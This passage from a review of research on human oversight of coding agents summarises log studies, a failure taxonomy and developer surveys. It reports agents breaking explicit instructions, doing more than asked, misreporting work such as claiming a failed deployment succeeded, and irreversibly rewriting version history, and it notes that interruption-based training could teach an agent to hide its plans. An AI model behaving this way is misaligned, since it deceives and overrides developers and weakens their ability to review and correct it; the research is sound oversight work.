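In SWE-chat, people interrupted the agent more often than it asked them questions, while Anthropic's study found the reverse. SWE-chat calls the low rate of agent questions surprising. Its examples of these questions use a special tool that presents the user with options, so the count may have missed questions the agent asked in ordinary text. The two studies also covered different developers, since SWE-chat includes only public projects.

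The collection also has rare data on developers correcting the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues traced the lines that agents wrote to the code that developers finally saved to the project. About 59% of the lines survived, the agents rewrote 8% themselves, and developers deleted 30% and replaced about 3% with their own version. Developers deleted about ten times as much agent code as they rewrote, so these sessions contain many rejections but few human examples of the right code.

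Failed sessions are probably underrepresented, because the tool doesn't save a session to the repository if the developer abandons everything the agent produced. The average success rating was 73 on a scale from 0 to 100. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and were rated zero, the average would be 59. Also, about 16% of the saved sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool.

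### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines developers' objections in 20,574 sessions. Of these sessions, 28% came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies share some data. A language model searched each session for disagreements between developer and agent, and a second pass removed those without enough support in the conversation, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

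| Problem | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | Turned a minimal change to one database column into a full migration |
| Misread the request | 27% | Built endless scrolling instead of separate pages |
| Misreported its work | 23% | Announced that a deployment had succeeded when it hadn't |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Made a change that caused tests to fail |
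| Misdiagnosed the problem | 12% | Blamed the cache for a fault in one file |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | Changed code in response to a question |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 3% | Used the wrong path |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can involve several problems. Only the faulty code and the bad commands are plainly technical errors that a test might catch. To notice that an agent broke an instruction or misread a request, someone has to know what the developer wanted. Agents that misreport their work also make end-of-run review harder, because a reviewer can't rely on the closing summary.

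The mix of problems differed between the command line and code editors. Violated instructions accounted for 49% of episodes on the command line and 32% in code editors, while faulty code accounted for 8% and 23%. The two groups used different agents for different kinds of task, so the interface may not be the cause. From February 2025 to April 2026, the overall rate of problems per message fell, but violated instructions and misreported work made up a growing share of the problems.

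The conversation showed a resolution in only 1,504 episodes, or 9%. In 91% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. The share of self-corrections is small partly because Tang and colleagues count an episode only if the developer objects, so an error that the agent repairs before anyone complains never enters the data. Takeovers are probably undercounted too, because they appear only if the developer mentions them in the chat.

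Developers were most likely to take over when the agent had done more than they asked; they did so in 13% of the resolved episodes of that kind. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to put back. The agent corrected itself most often after running a command incorrectly (20%), probably because the error message appeared at once.

Most episodes only wasted effort and reduced trust. About 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 of the 16,118 caused hard-to-reverse damage. In one of those 11, the agent rewrote the project's version history and deleted unsaved work. These figures describe agents under close supervision, and developers may have prevented worse damage by objecting in time.

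Even rare irreversible actions can matter in long runs. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible. If such actions occurred at random, 38% of 60-action runs would contain at least one. In practice, they probably cluster in certain kinds of task, such as emailing customers.

### One mistake in different records

If the agent rewrites the payment system without being asked, the developer's response determines which of these studies would count it.

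| Developer's response | Anthropic's interruption rate | SWE-chat | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupts the agent | Counted | Counted as an interruption | Counted if she explains her objection |
| Objects after the turn | Not counted | Counted as pushback | Counted |
| Repairs the code without comment | Not counted | Visible in the saved code | Not counted |
| Abandons all the work | Not counted | Session usually missing | Counted only if a log exists and she objects in it |
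| Never notices | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The last row describes the most serious gap. Because the logs don't list the errors that people missed, a rise in interruptions could mean either that the agent is making more mistakes or that developers are catching more of them.

### What developers say about their own habits

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about their work with coding agents. They published the survey in November, after collecting responses in August and September. The reasons people most often gave for intervening were close to what Tang and colleagues found in the logs:

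| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than they had requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

These are shares of developers, so someone who stopped one misguided run would count the same as someone who stopped fifty. The 65% therefore isn't comparable with the 32% of interruptions in which Claude Code users supplied context or a correction.

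Most developers also said they wanted the agent to pause and check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%). Among those who had intervened because an agent took too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it was exceeding the time or cost they expected, compared with 20% of the others. But developers who had stopped risky commands were not significantly more likely to want any particular kind of check-in.

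Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably more careful about approving an agent's actions. Of those who said they reviewed most or all generated code carefully, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Approving a familiar command quickly may be reasonable, but the survey covered actions such as reading passwords and changing production settings. A review of the finished code might not reveal that the agent had read a password.

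Although 83% of the developers surveyed said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of the ten supervision activities in the survey very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, 19% of the answers mentioned ways to limit or undo mistakes, such as checkpoints.

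These answers reflect what developers believe and remember, so they leave out errors that developers never noticed. The sample is also selective, since 64% of respondents lived in the United States. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out duplicate, careless and possibly automated responses.

The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* in July and August 2025 described their habits in more detail. Twelve of them worked at one company. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote files of standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. If the agent kept misunderstanding the plan, some wrote the most important piece of code themselves.

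The interviewees rarely watched the agent at work. Instead of reading each step, some took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. By contrast, 57% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The difference may be due to the samples, the interviewees' small tasks or the year between the studies. Some survey respondents may also have counted an occasional glance as watching.

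The developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished, and each correction gave them more to check. The agent might change other parts of the code while fixing one problem, so some developers felt they had to review everything again. To save time, several checked the agent's plan or its test results instead of the code. But a plan doesn't show whether the agent followed it, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the flaws that the supplied tests didn't catch.

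### Training on developers' corrections

None of these log studies trained an agent on the corrections it counted, so they don't show how much such training would help. Baumann and colleagues suggest that their session ratings could help train *reward models*, which score an agent's work during reinforcement learning. They report that other researchers have used SWE-chat to evaluate agents, by building coding tests with simulated users and by calibrating monitors. Tang and colleagues cite a technical report on Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor, as recent work that has begun to include agents' behaviour in training and evaluation.

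Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, but doesn't say whether it uses recorded interruptions in that training. The HiSentinel gate was trained partly on recorded questions to developers, but that doesn't train an agent to write better code.

The logs contain several kinds of possible training data. In a pushback message, the developer usually tells the agent what is wrong but leaves it to work out the right code. The 3% of lines that developers rewrote are closer to demonstrations. A restored checkpoint can provide two attempts from the same starting files, one of them discarded. Someone training an agent could treat the discarded attempt as the worse one, much as the robot method PHIL pairs a rejected plan with the operator's correction. But Anthropic also recommends checkpoints for exploring alternatives, so the discarded attempt may have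 been good. The developer may also have improved her message before the second attempt, in which case the agent was answering a different request.

If a company trained a coding agent by penalising the last action before each interruption, as RLIF does with robots, it would often penalise the agent for presenting a plan. The agent could avoid that penalty by writing code without showing a plan, and developers would lose the check where they reject the most.
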